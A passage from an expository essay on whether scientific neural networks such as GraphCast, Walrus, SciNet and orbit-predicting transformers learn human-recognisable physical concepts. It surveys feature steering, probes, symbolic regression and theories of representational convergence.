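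Some features in the trained model reflect the structure of its mesh rather than the weather. GraphCast's designers built the mesh by repeatedly dividing the faces of a twenty-sided solid, and points from the early rounds have extra long-distance connections. Features that pick out these points match no meteorological category, but anyone who knows how the mesh was made can understand them. They may not result from training, since the random network has the same mesh.

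### Strengthening a hurricane from inside

To find out whether GraphCast uses its cyclone feature, MacMillan and Ouellette changed the feature's strength during a forecast of Hurricane Ida. They started from 28 August 2021, when Ida was beginning to intensify rapidly, and followed the same procedure at every forecast step:

1. *Split the activation.* They ran GraphCast up to the eighth layer and used the autoencoder to rebuild each point's activation *v* from its features. The rebuilt version *v̂* is imperfect, so they saved the error, *v* − *v̂*.
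2. *Scale the feature.* They multiplied the cyclone feature by 1 + *γ* and left the other features alone. A *γ* of 0.1 strengthens it by 10 per cent, and a *γ* of −0.5 halves it.
3. *Restore the error.* They rebuilt the activation from the edited features and added the saved error back, so that flaws in the autoencoder would not affect the forecast.
4. *Run the forecast.* The remaining layers completed the six-hour forecast, and the cycle ran 40 times to cover ten days.

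Because the error goes back in, everything cancels except the intended change:

*v*(edited) = *v* + *γf d*

In this formula, *f* is the cyclone feature's activity at that point and *d* is the feature's direction in the dictionary. Because *f* is zero where the feature is inactive, the edit acts only where the model already detects a cyclone.

Strengthening the feature gave Ida faster winds and lower central pressure, and weakening it had the opposite effect. Ida kept roughly the same path and still died out over land, except at the largest increase, 50 per cent, which produced a physically impossible runaway storm. Feedback may be responsible, since a stronger storm activates the feature more, which makes the next increase larger. MacMillan and Ouellette report that the other cyclones they tried responded similarly.

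They then checked the edited forecasts against three physical constraints. Hydrostatic balance requires pressure to fall with height at the rate set by the weight of the air. Conservation of mass requires air that flows in from the sides to leave upwards or downwards. The third constraint, gradient wind balance, applies to air circling the eye of a storm:

*g* ∂*Z*/∂*r* = *v*²/*r* + *fv*

The left side is the inward pull of the pressure gradient. *Z* is the height of a surface of equal pressure, *r* the distance from the eye and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. On the right, *v* is now the wind speed around the eye and *f* the Coriolis parameter, which reflects the Earth's rotation. At Ida's latitude on landfall, *f* is about 0.00007 per second. A wind of 40 metres per second at 100 kilometres from the eye therefore requires the pressure surface to rise by about 1.9 metres per kilometre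 away from the eye. If the wind increases by 10 per cent, the slope must increase by about 20 per cent, to 2.3 metres per kilometre. An edit that increased only the wind speeds would break this relation. In the edited forecasts with moderate values of *γ*, wind and pressure changed together as the equation requires.

When MacMillan and Ouellette halved GraphCast's cyclone feature, Ida weakened in the model's forecast, so the forecast depended partly on that feature. This is the best evidence here that a physics emulator uses a concept people recognise. Simon and Zou, by contrast, had only increased their collagen features. Removing the cyclone feature entirely would show how much the forecast depended on it, but MacMillan and Ouellette did not test this.

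The physical checks are less informative about the feature itself. MacMillan and Ouellette raise the possibility that the eight layers after the edit restore the balance between wind and pressure whatever their input. Results from Beylich and colleagues give this explanation some support. In three weather models, including GraphCast, they found that large-scale patterns were in balance throughout, while small-scale ones became more balanced with each layer.

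The experiment also cannot show whether the category is "cyclone" or, say, "strong rotation over warm sea", because strengthening either one inside a hurricane would probably strengthen the hurricane. Scaling has no effect where the feature is inactive, so to distinguish the two, researchers would have to add the feature to other kinds of weather and see what developed.

In *Beyond Linear Superposition*, Cheon (2026) added a feature's direction in a smaller weather model called SONNY. The feature was most active over western Europe on 27 June 2019, at the height of a heatwave, and its pattern overlapped the blocking high-pressure system behind the heat. Adding its direction during forecasts of that heatwave warmed Europe by up to 1.42 °C on average, and by more than 3 °C in parts of France and the Iberian Peninsula. The warming was almost exactly proportional to the amount added. Cheon takes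 this as a sign that the feature encodes heatwave intensity, but the edit came at the model's last full-width block, after which little computation remains that could make the response nonlinear. The paper's abstract also describes a typhoon feature as confirmed by steering, although the reported experiment steers only the heatwave feature.

### Directions for vortices, diffusion and speed

Walrus is a much larger network, with 1.3 billion parameters in 40 blocks, trained on simulations ranging from exploding stars to sound waves. In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) looked for physical concepts in it without a dictionary.

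Their method is difference-of-means steering. They chose simulations of shear flow, in which layers of fluid slide past one another, and sorted them into runs where vortices formed and runs where the flow stayed smooth. They recorded the activations in the last block, standardised them, and subtracted one average from the other:

Δ = mean(*a* | vortices) − mean(*a* | smooth flow)

To steer a new simulation, they added this direction to the activation *a* at every step:

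*a*′ = *a* + *αc*Δ

The number *α* sets the strength and sign of the push, and *c* adjusts it to the sizes of *a* and Δ. They then rescaled *a*′ to the length of *a*, so the edit changed only the activation's direction.

Subtracting the direction prevented vortices from forming. This result alone is weak evidence, because Walrus predicts how the flow changes from one step to the next, so an edit that suppressed all change would also keep a smooth flow smooth. Adding the direction to a smooth flow is a harder test, and it produced well-formed vortices at an *α* of about 0.4 to 0.5.

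Fear and colleagues used the same method to find a direction for diffusion, from flows that mixed at different rates, and one for speed, from the same simulations sampled at different frame rates. They also tried the vortex and speed directions in systems they had not used to construct them.

| Simulated system | Direction added | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shear flow | Vortex | Vortices form in a smooth flow |
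| Shear flow | Diffusion | The boundary between fluids blurs |
| Shear flow | Speed | The vortex forms earlier |
| Fluid heated from below | Vortex | Convection starts earlier and grows larger |
| Gases with shock fronts | Vortex | More and larger swirls, especially along the shocks |
| Gases with shock fronts | Speed | The shocks advance faster |
| Reacting chemicals | Vortex | Small moving spots turn into spirals |

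The last row is the most surprising, because the chemical simulation contains no flowing fluid and so has no vortices in the usual sense. Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus has an abstract representation of rotation or spiralling that applies across different kinds of physics.

How strongly the evidence supports a general concept depends on the version of Δ. The full version has a separate value for every position in the flow, so it can imprint an average vortex at fixed positions. Two results are consistent with this. Subtracting it from a shear flow turned the pressure pattern into its mirror image, although removing rotation should have flattened the pattern. In the fluid heated from below, adding and subtracting it both increased convection. The other version averages Δ over all positions into one list of numbers, which carries no information about where a vortex should go. With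 this version, adding and subtracting had opposite effects, and it also produced the effects in the other systems in the table. These results, unlike those from the full version, favour a general concept.

The edits are weaker evidence that Walrus uses the concept to make predictions. Each edit is made in the last block, just before the decoder turns activations into a flow, so within a single step it can do little more than change the output directly. Over later steps, the rest of the network processes the altered flow, and a vortex can develop as the model would normally predict. Fear and colleagues leave open whether Walrus starts a vortex in a physically valid way, simulates slightly different physics, or only makes the output look more like a vortex. When they applied the edit to a flow that was far from forming vortices, the velocity and pressure fields became badly distorted.

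### Enstrophy and the features of Walrus

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, studied shear flow in the same model but let an autoencoder choose the categories. They trained it on the twentieth block, halfway through the network, and obtained 22,528 features. To decide which were worth examining, they compared each feature with enstrophy, a measure of the total rotation in a flow:

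*E* = ∫ *ω*² d*x*

The vorticity *ω* is the local rate of spin, and the integral adds up its square over the whole flow. Squaring prevents clockwise and anticlockwise vortices from cancelling. It also makes a vortex spinning twice as fast over the same area contribute four times as much.

For each moment in a simulation, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald added up a feature's activity across the flow. They then ranked the moments by that total and by enstrophy. The highest correlation between the two rankings was 0.85. Randomly shuffling the enstrophy values gave a significance threshold of 0.30, which about 1 per cent of features would exceed by chance. About 10 per cent did, although one of the paper's captions says 6 per cent. They conclude that enstrophy does not single out the features that matter.

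A shared trend could produce many of these correlations. In this kind of flow, friction removes enstrophy faster than the flow creates it, so the total tends to fall as the simulation runs. Any feature that fades over time, for whatever reason, will then correlate with enstrophy. Shuffling the values removes this trend, so the resulting threshold is too easy to pass. The sea-ice features in GraphCast raise the same problem, with a yearly cycle instead of a steady decline.

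Maps of where the features were active were no clearer. Early in two simulations with different settings, the same features marked the same places. For example, one marked channels of fluid moving in one direction, and another marked channels moving in the opposite direction. This agreement had mostly disappeared by the later snapshots. Features that had covered a recognisable region broke up, moved or faded, even where the flow contained similarly shaped vortices. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald acknowledge that the autoencoder or their choice of layer might be the cause, and that with more than 20,000 features it is easy to see what one expects to see.

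### Why both Walrus studies can be right

The two studies looked at different parts of the network. Fear and colleagues edited the last block, where the activations are about to be converted into velocities and pressures, so we would expect a simple direction for vortices there. Walrus may represent the flow quite differently in its middle blocks.

The studies also used methods that find different things. Difference-of-means steering computes the average difference in activations between two groups that people have chosen. It will return a direction whether or not the model represents "vortex" as a single feature. An autoencoder finds directions that recur in the activations, and a vortex may involve many of them. Suppose that 100 features, at right angles to one another, contribute equally to the difference between vortices and smooth flow. The vortex direction would then have a cosine similarity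 of only 1/√100, or 0.1, with each feature's direction. Adding the whole direction could still create a vortex, although no single feature would look like a vortex detector.

If this is what happens in Walrus, people can express one of their own concepts in the model's terms, but the model's own categories, which are the subject of the worry about alien abstractions, remain unexplained. Researchers could test this account by calculating the vortex direction at the twentieth block and counting how many dictionary features are needed to build it. They could then remove the direction while the model processes flows with natural vortices and see whether its forecasts get worse.

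A study of a simpler emulator suggests another reason why features might seem to change role. *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* (Hu, Glatt and Liu, 2026) examines a network that predicts the flow behind a cylinder, where vortices break away at regular intervals. Some of the network's features come in pairs that oscillate at the same frequency, about a quarter of a cycle apart, like a sine and a cosine. Each feature in a pair rises and falls as vortices pass, while the relation between the two stays fairly steady. Someone who looked at one of them in a few snapshots would see it appear and disappear beside similar vortices. Shear flow is less regular, so it is uncertain whether the features in Walrus behave the same way.

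Hu and colleagues used the pairs to try to shift the emulator's vortices in time by about a third of a cycle. Rotating the two members of each pair together, so that one gained what the other lost, closed 26.1 per cent of the gap between the original prediction and the shifted one. The same procedure closed 16.0 per cent with principal components, a standard way of summarising data, and 4.1 per cent with the raw activations. They tested only one kind of flow and one time shift, and chose the settings on the same simulation they used for scoring.

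Simpler edits to individual features failed. Adding a constant had no effect, multiplying by a constant more than doubled the error, and holding the features at fixed values made it almost six times as large. These are standard ways to test whether a model uses a feature. If Hu and colleagues had only tried adding a constant, they might have concluded that the emulator ignored these features, even though rotating them in pairs controls the timing of its vortices.

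## Controlled experiments in which the true physical law is known

The features of Walrus are hard to judge partly because nobody knows which categories a good fluid model should have. In small systems with known laws, the experimenter knows every quantity that matters, so gaps in a database cannot explain a mismatch between the network's variables and the right ones. Small networks also take little compute to train, so researchers can change one design choice at a time and see which concepts appear. However, a pendulum has only a few relevant variables, and findings about it may not carry over to proteins or the atmosphere.

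### Sun-centred angles from Earth-based data

*Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2018) introduced SciNet, a network based on a simplified picture of how physicists work. An encoder compresses observations into a few numbers, the latent variables, and a decoder predicts the answers to questions about the system from those numbers alone. When trained on a damped pendulum with three latent variables, SciNet stored the spring constant in one and the damping factor in another, and left the third almost constant. For a simulated collision between two particles, a version with one latent variable stored the total angular momentum.

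In their best-known experiment, Iten and colleagues simulated weekly observations of the Sun and Mars from Earth over the lifetime of Copernicus. SciNet received the angles of both at one time and had to predict them at later times. Mars's motion is awkward to describe using angles seen from Earth, because the planet usually drifts one way against the stars but sometimes reverses for several weeks. After training, SciNet's two latent variables were linear combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun.

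The design left SciNet few alternatives. Iten and colleagues allowed it to update each latent variable only by adding a constant at every time step:

*r*(next week) = *r*(this week) + *c*

The original experiment also used simulated circular orbits, on which Earth advances about 6.9 degrees a week around the Sun and Mars about 3.7. Those angles follow the rule of uniform change exactly, as do their linear combinations, but the angle of Mars as seen from Earth does not. On a real, elliptical orbit, a planet speeds up as it approaches the Sun, so even its Sun-centred angle would not change uniformly. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) describes the original result as conditional on hidden quantities that change uniformly, and reports the same linear combinations in its own version of the experiment.

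The variables SciNet found also suit an Earth-centred system, so the result favours Copernicus less than it appears to. The arrow from Earth to Mars is the sum of an arrow from Earth to the Sun and another from the Sun to Mars. An astronomer who puts Earth at the centre can add the same two arrows in the opposite order. This produces a large circle around Earth and a smaller circle whose centre moves along the large one, much as in Ptolemy's system. The same two angles still advance steadily, though one is shifted by half a turn.

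### A double pendulum on video

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, imposed no such rule on how variables change. They worked from videos of nine physical systems, including a double pendulum, in which one arm hangs from the end of another. Physicists describe its state with four variables, the angle and angular velocity of each arm. The network received only pixels, 49,152 numbers per frame. The method had three steps:

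1. *Predict the video.* A network compressed two successive frames into a list of numbers and predicted the next two frames from it. The list was still much longer than necessary.
2. *Count the variables.* If the lists from many moments lie on a surface with *d* dimensions, the number of neighbours within a small distance *r* of any point grows as *rᵈ*. Doubling the distance gives four times as many neighbours on a two-dimensional surface and sixteen times as many on a four-dimensional one.
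3. *Compress again.* Another network squeezed the list into exactly *d* numbers, which Chen and colleagues call neural state variables.

The method gave the correct count of four for the double pendulum after Chen and colleagues rounded its raw estimate to the nearest even number. They did this because positions and velocities come in pairs, so the rounding relies on known physics. Columbia Engineering (2022), the researchers' own faculty, reported a raw estimate of 4.7, while *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) obtained 3.52 with the same method, and both round to four this way.

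According to Columbia Engineering, two of the four variables loosely corresponded to the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations of known quantities, but found no good match. When they restarted the program, it produced the same number of variables, but different ones.

Even so, Chen and colleagues were able to train a small network to estimate the familiar quantities from the four variables, with errors of about 10 degrees for each angle and 88 and 127 degrees per second for the two angular velocities. This is compatible with the failure to match the variables one by one, because any four numbers that fully describe the pendulum must contain its angles and velocities in some form. A flexible enough probe should therefore be able to recover them, even if none of the four numbers is itself an angle or a velocity.

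### Coordinates that work equally well

More than one pair of variables can describe the motion of a single pendulum. One pair is its angle *θ* and angular velocity *ω*. For small swings, and with time measured in suitable units, *θ* changes at the rate *ω*, and *ω* changes at the rate −*θ*.

| Variables | Rates of change | Values when *θ* = 0.3 and *ω* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Angle *θ* and angular velocity *ω* | *ω* and −*θ* | 0.3 and 0.4 |
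| Sum *u* = *θ* + *ω* and difference *v* = *θ* − *ω* | −*v* and *u* | 0.7 and −0.1 |
| Size of swing *A* = √(*θ*² + *ω*²) and phase *φ* | 0 and −1 | 0.5 and 53° |

Anyone who knows one pair can calculate the others, so all three give equally accurate predictions. The sum and difference obey a law as short as the one for angle and angular velocity, and the size and phase obey a shorter one, since the size never changes and the phase changes at a constant rate. A network with SciNet's add-a-constant rule would probably learn the size and phase. Physicists usually start from angle and angular velocity because, as Chen and colleagues note, they can measure them directly.

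An unfamiliar variable is therefore weak evidence of an alien concept. The sum *θ* + *ω* has no standard name, but anyone who knows the two terms can understand it. The unexplained variables of the double pendulum may likewise be combinations of ordinary angles and velocities. They would then represent something familiar in an unfamiliar way, just as Vlerick's bat and frog locate the same fly differently. If the conversion to angles and velocities were too complicated for anyone to write down, the variables would still meet the "great difficulty" half of the definition of an alien abstraction.

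Later researchers made such variables more orderly by requiring them to change smoothly over time. With this constraint, *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) obtained coherent trajectories for systems that had looked highly disorganised without it. In *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition*, the learned variables also changed continuously, whereas those from the older method jumped. For a single pendulum, one variable decreased as the arm's angle increased. The variables still did not correspond directly to the standard quantities, according to the paper, because state variables are not unique.

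### How a transformer predicts a spring

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) asked in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* whether transformers use methods people know or an "alien physics" that is hard to decipher. They trained 25 small transformers on simple harmonic oscillators, such as a weight bouncing on a spring without friction. Each transformer received a series of positions *x* and velocities *v*, separated by a time step Δ*t*, and had to predict the next pair.

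There is an exact formula for this prediction, in which *ω*₀ sets how fast the weight oscillates:

*x*(next) = *x* cos(*ω*₀Δ*t*) + (*v*/*ω*₀) sin(*ω*₀Δ*t*)

*v*(next) = *v* cos(*ω*₀Δ*t*) − *ω*₀*x* sin(*ω*₀Δ*t*)

The four coefficients of *x* and *v* form a table called the matrix exponential. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the matrix exponential method with two textbook approximations. A Taylor expansion replaces the sines and cosines with a few powers of Δ*t*, and a linear multistep method combines the rates of change at several earlier moments.

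Each method requires an intermediate, a quantity that is neither an input nor an output, such as the four coefficients above. The researchers proposed four criteria for deciding whether a transformer uses a method:

1. *Encoding.* A probe can recover the intermediate from the activations.
2. *Performance.* Transformers that encode the intermediate better also predict better.
3. *Explanatory power.* A probe run in reverse, from the intermediate to the activations, accounts for most of the variation in some activation. This suggests that part of the network is devoted to the intermediate.
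4. *Intervention.* Researchers can replace an activation with one rebuilt from the intermediate alone and the transformer still predicts well. If they alter the intermediate first, the prediction changes accordingly.

They developed the criteria on an easier task, predicting *y* = *wx* from examples, where the intermediate is the number *w*. Even on this task, the intervention fully succeeded in only 4 of 25 transformers. The results for the spring were clearer. In the table, *R*² is the share of variation that a probe accounts for, and a perfect score is 1.

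| Criterion | Multistep | Taylor | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding (highest *R*²) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation of encoding with performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Explanatory power (highest *R*²) | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Transformers that beat guessing after the intervention | 11 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 18 of 25 |

The scores for the two approximations may be a by-product of the matrix exponential. When Kantamneni and colleagues built artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone, the approximations scored about as well on encoding and explanatory power as they had in the real transformers.

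The training data help explain why the model learned the exact method rather than an approximation. Some time steps were as long as a full oscillation, and the approximations are accurate only for short ones. If *ω*₀ is 1 and the weight starts at rest at *x* = 1, its true position after a step of 3 is −0.99, but a Taylor expansion up to the third power of Δ*t* gives −3.5. Data with only short steps might have led to a different method.

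These criteria go well beyond a probe, and the interventions are good evidence that the transformers use the coefficients. They are weaker evidence about the whole method, because the researchers compared only three candidates. For example, a transformer could also predict exactly from the last two positions:

*x*(next) = 2 cos(*ω*₀Δ*t*) *x* − *x*(previous)

The only coefficient that varies here is twice an entry of the matrix exponential, so a transformer that used this formula might score well on the same tests. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that the transformer may use other methods alongside the matrix exponential. The evidence also weakened when they added friction, with the highest explanatory power of the matrix exponential falling from 0.78 to 0.16, barely above the 0.15 for the multistep method.

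### The law of gravity from a network built around forces

Orbital motion is a harder test because people have successfully described it in more than one way. Kepler described the shapes of orbits, and Newton later explained them with a force. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, recovered Newton's law from 30 years of data on 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons).

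They used a graph network, which has a node for each body and a link between every pair. For each link, a small neural network calculated an interaction from the displacement between the two bodies and a learned number for each of them. The larger model then added up the interactions on each body and divided the total by that body's number to get its acceleration. After training, the researchers searched for a short formula that reproduced the output of the small network. This technique, symbolic regression, tries many combinations of variables and operations and rewards both accuracy and brevity. After more than a hundred million candidates, the best formula was Newton's:

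*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

The learned numbers matched the masses of the bodies with an average error of 9.1 per cent. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the small network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6 per cent. The formula also predicted orbits more accurately than the network they had extracted it from.

Much of Newton's theory was built into the model. It assumed that bodies interact in pairs and that the interaction on one body is equal and opposite to that on the other, which is Newton's third law. It also divided the total interaction on each body by a fixed number for that body to get its acceleration, which is his second law, *F* = *ma*, so the model already had places for a force and a mass. How the force depends on the masses and the distance still had to be found from data. Finding this was a real discovery, but it is poor evidence that a network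 would arrive at the concept of force unaided. Lemos and colleagues say the result was possible only because of such assumptions.

### Accurate orbits without Newtonian forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) removed those assumptions. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. The model received the planets' positions as a sequence of tokens, as a language model receives words, and predicted the next ones. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an *R*² above 0.9999.

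To find out whether the transformer had learned Newtonian mechanics, the researchers devised the inductive bias probe. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others when the data allow several. A physicist who saw a few values of an unknown quantity would guess that it depended on masses, positions and velocities, which make up the state of a Newtonian system. The probe tests whether a model generalises in the same way:

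1. *Create small tasks.* The researchers made 100 datasets of 100 examples each. In each dataset, the value to predict was a different linear function of the true state.
2. *Train copies.* They trained a separate copy of the transformer on each dataset.
3. *Compare predictions.* They ran every copy on the same new sequences and calculated, for each pair of sequences *i* and *j*, how similar the predictions were:

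   similarity(*i*, *j*) = −average of (*m*(*i*) − *m*(*j*))²

Here *m*(*i*) is a copy's prediction for sequence *i*, and the average is over all the copies.
4. *Compare with an oracle.* They repeated the procedure with an oracle, a simple model that received the true state directly. If the transformer generalised from the state, it would make similar predictions for the same pairs of sequences as the oracle did.

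The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state. An ordinary probe could have missed this, because a model may encode the state without relying on it when learning something new.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the transformer to predict the force on a planet and used symbolic regression to summarise its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and obtained five different laws. This was the first:

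*F* ∝ [sin(1 / sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1 / (1/*r* + *m*₂)

The same procedure recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions every time. An orbit contains very little information about the mass of a small planet, but this does not fully explain the failure, because the researchers supplied two force values from every test system and only the distance varied within each system.

The strange formula is more likely a poor summary of inconsistent predictions than an alien law of gravity. Symbolic regression returns a formula whether or not there is a law to find. The formula for the second sample was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not include distance and always lies between 0.54 and 1. Orbit sizes in these simulations varied by a factor of 140, so distance alone could change the true force by a factor of nearly 20,000. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer relied on piecemeal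 rules that did not extend to new tasks.

The model could predict the planets' positions without calculating forces, because the simulation left out the planets' pull on one another. Each planet repeated the same ellipse indefinitely, so a model that could continue an ellipse would predict the next position perfectly. The researchers also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses and again failed to recover Newton's law, but this test had the same limitation because two isolated bodies also follow ellipses.

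In the board game Othello, the same kind of test showed more clearly what models had learned instead. Models trained to predict moves tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same legal moves. This grouping suits a model that only has to predict the next move, but it is of little use to an Othello player because two such boards may favour different sides. People can easily understand it once it is pointed out.

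### From ellipses to forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the transformer had failed and made three changes to its design, none of which involves gravity, force or mass.

Vafa and colleagues divided each axis into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. The tokens for neighbouring bins start out as unrelated as those for distant ones, so the transformer has to learn which places are close together. Liu and colleagues found that the best linear probe for position in the trained model had an *R*² of only about 0.86. A circular orbit became four blurred clouds. Without accurate positions, a model cannot calculate distances or the forces that depend on them. Using fewer bins helped, but the simplest fix was to give the transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

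*Noise during training.* Predictions of continuous positions tend to drift because each small error becomes part of the next input. In the transformer's predictions, planets soon fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the model to correct such errors. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than tokens at every dataset size. Without noise, they could do worse than tokens on large datasets, which may explain why Vafa and colleagues had preferred tokens.

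*A short memory.* The first two changes produced accurate orbits but still no precise representation of force. That appeared only when Liu and colleagues restricted the transformer to the two most recent positions. Two positions are enough for a Newtonian calculation:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δ*t*)² × acceleration

For example, take a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where gravity at that distance causes an acceleration of 1 towards the sun. It is now at (1, 0), and 0.2 time units ago it was at (0.980, −0.199). If it carried straight on, it would reach (1.020, 0.199). Gravity shifts it 0.04 towards the sun, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

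Liu and colleagues then used linear probes to look for Newton's force and for the quantities that define Kepler's ellipses, such as their length and width.

| Positions available to the transformer | Force (*R*²) | Shape of the ellipse (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The same architecture, trained on the same kind of orbits, therefore came to represent either Newton's concepts or Kepler's, depending on how much of the past it could use. The differences in *R*² are larger than they look, since a value of 0.9 leaves about a hundred times as much variation unexplained as 0.999. However, the probes show only that the quantities can be decoded. The task was also easier than the earlier one because every simulated sun had the same mass, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. Running the inductive bias probe on the short-memory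 model would show whether the model also applies the force to new problems.

Both versions contain concepts that people already had. The transformer with the longer memory predicted orbits better, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A researcher who selected models only for accuracy would therefore have ended up with ellipses. The assumptions built into *From Kepler to Newton* are simple and general, as described in its abstract for the International Conference on Machine Learning, but the researchers chose a memory of two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs exactly two.

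Premise 1 of the argument for alien concepts, that a learner's concepts depend on its data, is therefore true but incomplete. Models trained on orbits learned angles, ellipses, forces or a patchwork of rules, depending on what their designers had built in. Designers of scientific networks usually build in assumptions that have proved useful in their field, so familiar concepts may appear even without labels. GraphCast also takes two input states and passes messages between neighbouring points, which builds in the assumption that the weather depends mainly on the recent past and on what is nearby.

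## Whether different models converge on the same representation

Researchers who compare models from different laboratories often find that inputs close together in one model tend to be close together in others. This might seem surprising, given that a change in memory length can replace Newton's concepts with Kepler's. There are several theories of why the models agree, and they differ on whether the agreement should last.

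### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that a wide range of learners arrive at approximately the same abstractions, and that most human concepts are among them. *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, a set of Topos Institute slides on the hypothesis, treats an abstraction as a summary of whatever information about one part of the world is relevant far away. For example, a litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but their individual positions and speeds make almost no difference across the room, and a few overall quantities, such as temperature and pressure, are enough for most predictions.

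Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned the idea into mathematics. A latent variable is a quantity that a learner infers instead of observing. It is a natural latent Λ of two observed things, *X*₁ and *X*₂, if it meets two conditions:

1. *Mediation.* Once Λ is known, *X*₁ and *X*₂ carry no further information about each other: *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).
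2. *Redundancy.* Either observation alone is enough to work out Λ: *H*(Λ | *X*₁) = *H*(Λ | *X*₂) = 0, where *H* is the remaining uncertainty in bits.

Suppose, for example, that one of two touching residues is always lysine or arginine (positive), the other is always glutamate or aspartate (negative), and all eight ordered pairs are equally common. Let Λ be the sign of the charge at the first position. Either residue reveals Λ, so Λ is redundant. Once Λ is known, the identity of one residue gives no further information about the other, so Λ also mediates. The exact amino acid at the first position mediates too, but it is not redundant, because the second residue reveals only the first one's charge.

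Real cases are usually approximate. If the charges were opposite only 95 per cent of the time, the second residue would leave about 0.29 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about Λ. Wentworth and Lorell prove that their results still hold approximately when the conditions are only approximately met.

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that any variable that mediates between the observations determines any variable that is redundant across them. A redundant variable is information the observations share, and a mediator has to account for everything they share. A network that fully explained the link between the two residues would therefore contain the sign of the charge somewhere in its variables, even if their form were unfamiliar. They also prove a converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee.

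The theorem assumes that both learners make the same predictions about the observations, which limits what it implies about alien concepts. If a human concept is a natural latent, it can be calculated from the variables of any network that predicts and explains the data equally well. This would help explain why probes succeed so often. To calculate the network's concepts from ours, people would need their own explanation of the data that predicts as well as the network does. Biologists have something close to this for residue contacts, in Potts models, but not for everything ESM-2 predicts. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the conversion is simple. It could be as awkward as the one from the pendulum's unfamiliar coordinates to angles and velocities, or much worse.

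### Competence or shared conditions

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks with different objectives, data and types of input are converging on the same statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on a cave wall, which the paper uses as an analogy for training data. They expect convergence partly because fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, and partly because larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best one.

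Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks had similar representations, while the weaker models' representations varied more. On Wikipedia images and their captions, language models that predicted text better also had representations more similar to those of vision models. They acknowledge that learners with different senses may never converge completely, since touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

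*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post from May 2026, accepts that models agree and compares this agreement to convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both had to swim fast without wasting energy. Squid hunt in the same water, but they have no backbone and look quite different. Learners should likewise arrive at the same abstraction when their data and pressures are similar, and they may stop agreeing when either changes. Bosch and colleagues' umwelt hypothesis also attributes agreement to overlapping constraints.

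The post's example of a break comes from image classifiers. A network may label ordinary photographs of apples just as people do, yet label one a toaster after a change that people barely notice. Its category matches ours only on natural photographs. Classifiers that had to give consistent answers at several resolutions ended up much closer to people. To make one mistake a cloud for a mountain, an attacker has to add a dark outline and leave the white parts as snow, which also makes the picture look more like a mountain to us.

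One comment on the post objects that the relevant pressures are nearly universal, since every learner benefits from predicting well and saving time and memory. Convergence would be a far less interesting claim if it required much more than that.

If models converge because they are good at their tasks, better models should have more similar representations even when they were trained on different data. If they converge because they were trained under similar conditions, the similarity should depend heavily on the training data and disappear on unfamiliar inputs.

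### How to measure agreement

Researchers can compare two models by checking which molecules each model places close together. They cannot compare the activations number by number, because one model may use 256 numbers for a molecule and another 1,280, and the two sets of numbers do not correspond. To measure the overlap, they list each molecule's *k* nearest neighbours in each model and calculate the share that appear on both lists. The average share over all molecules is the mutual nearest-neighbour score.

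Suppose that two models each reduce a molecule to a single number. Model A places methanol, ethanol and propanol at 1, 2 and 3, and benzene, aniline and toluene at 11, 12 and 13. Model B places the same six at 0, 2, 5, 6, 9 and 10. With *k* = 2, the neighbours are:

| Molecule | Nearest two in model A | Nearest two in model B | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methanol | ethanol, propanol | ethanol, propanol | 1 |
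| Ethanol | methanol, propanol | methanol, propanol | 1 |
| Propanol | ethanol, methanol | benzene, ethanol | 0.5 |
| Benzene | aniline, toluene | propanol, aniline | 0.5 |
| Aniline | benzene, toluene | toluene, benzene | 1 |
| Toluene | aniline, benzene | aniline, benzene | 1 |

The score is 5/6, or about 0.83. Both models separate alcohols from ring-shaped molecules, though model B blurs the border.

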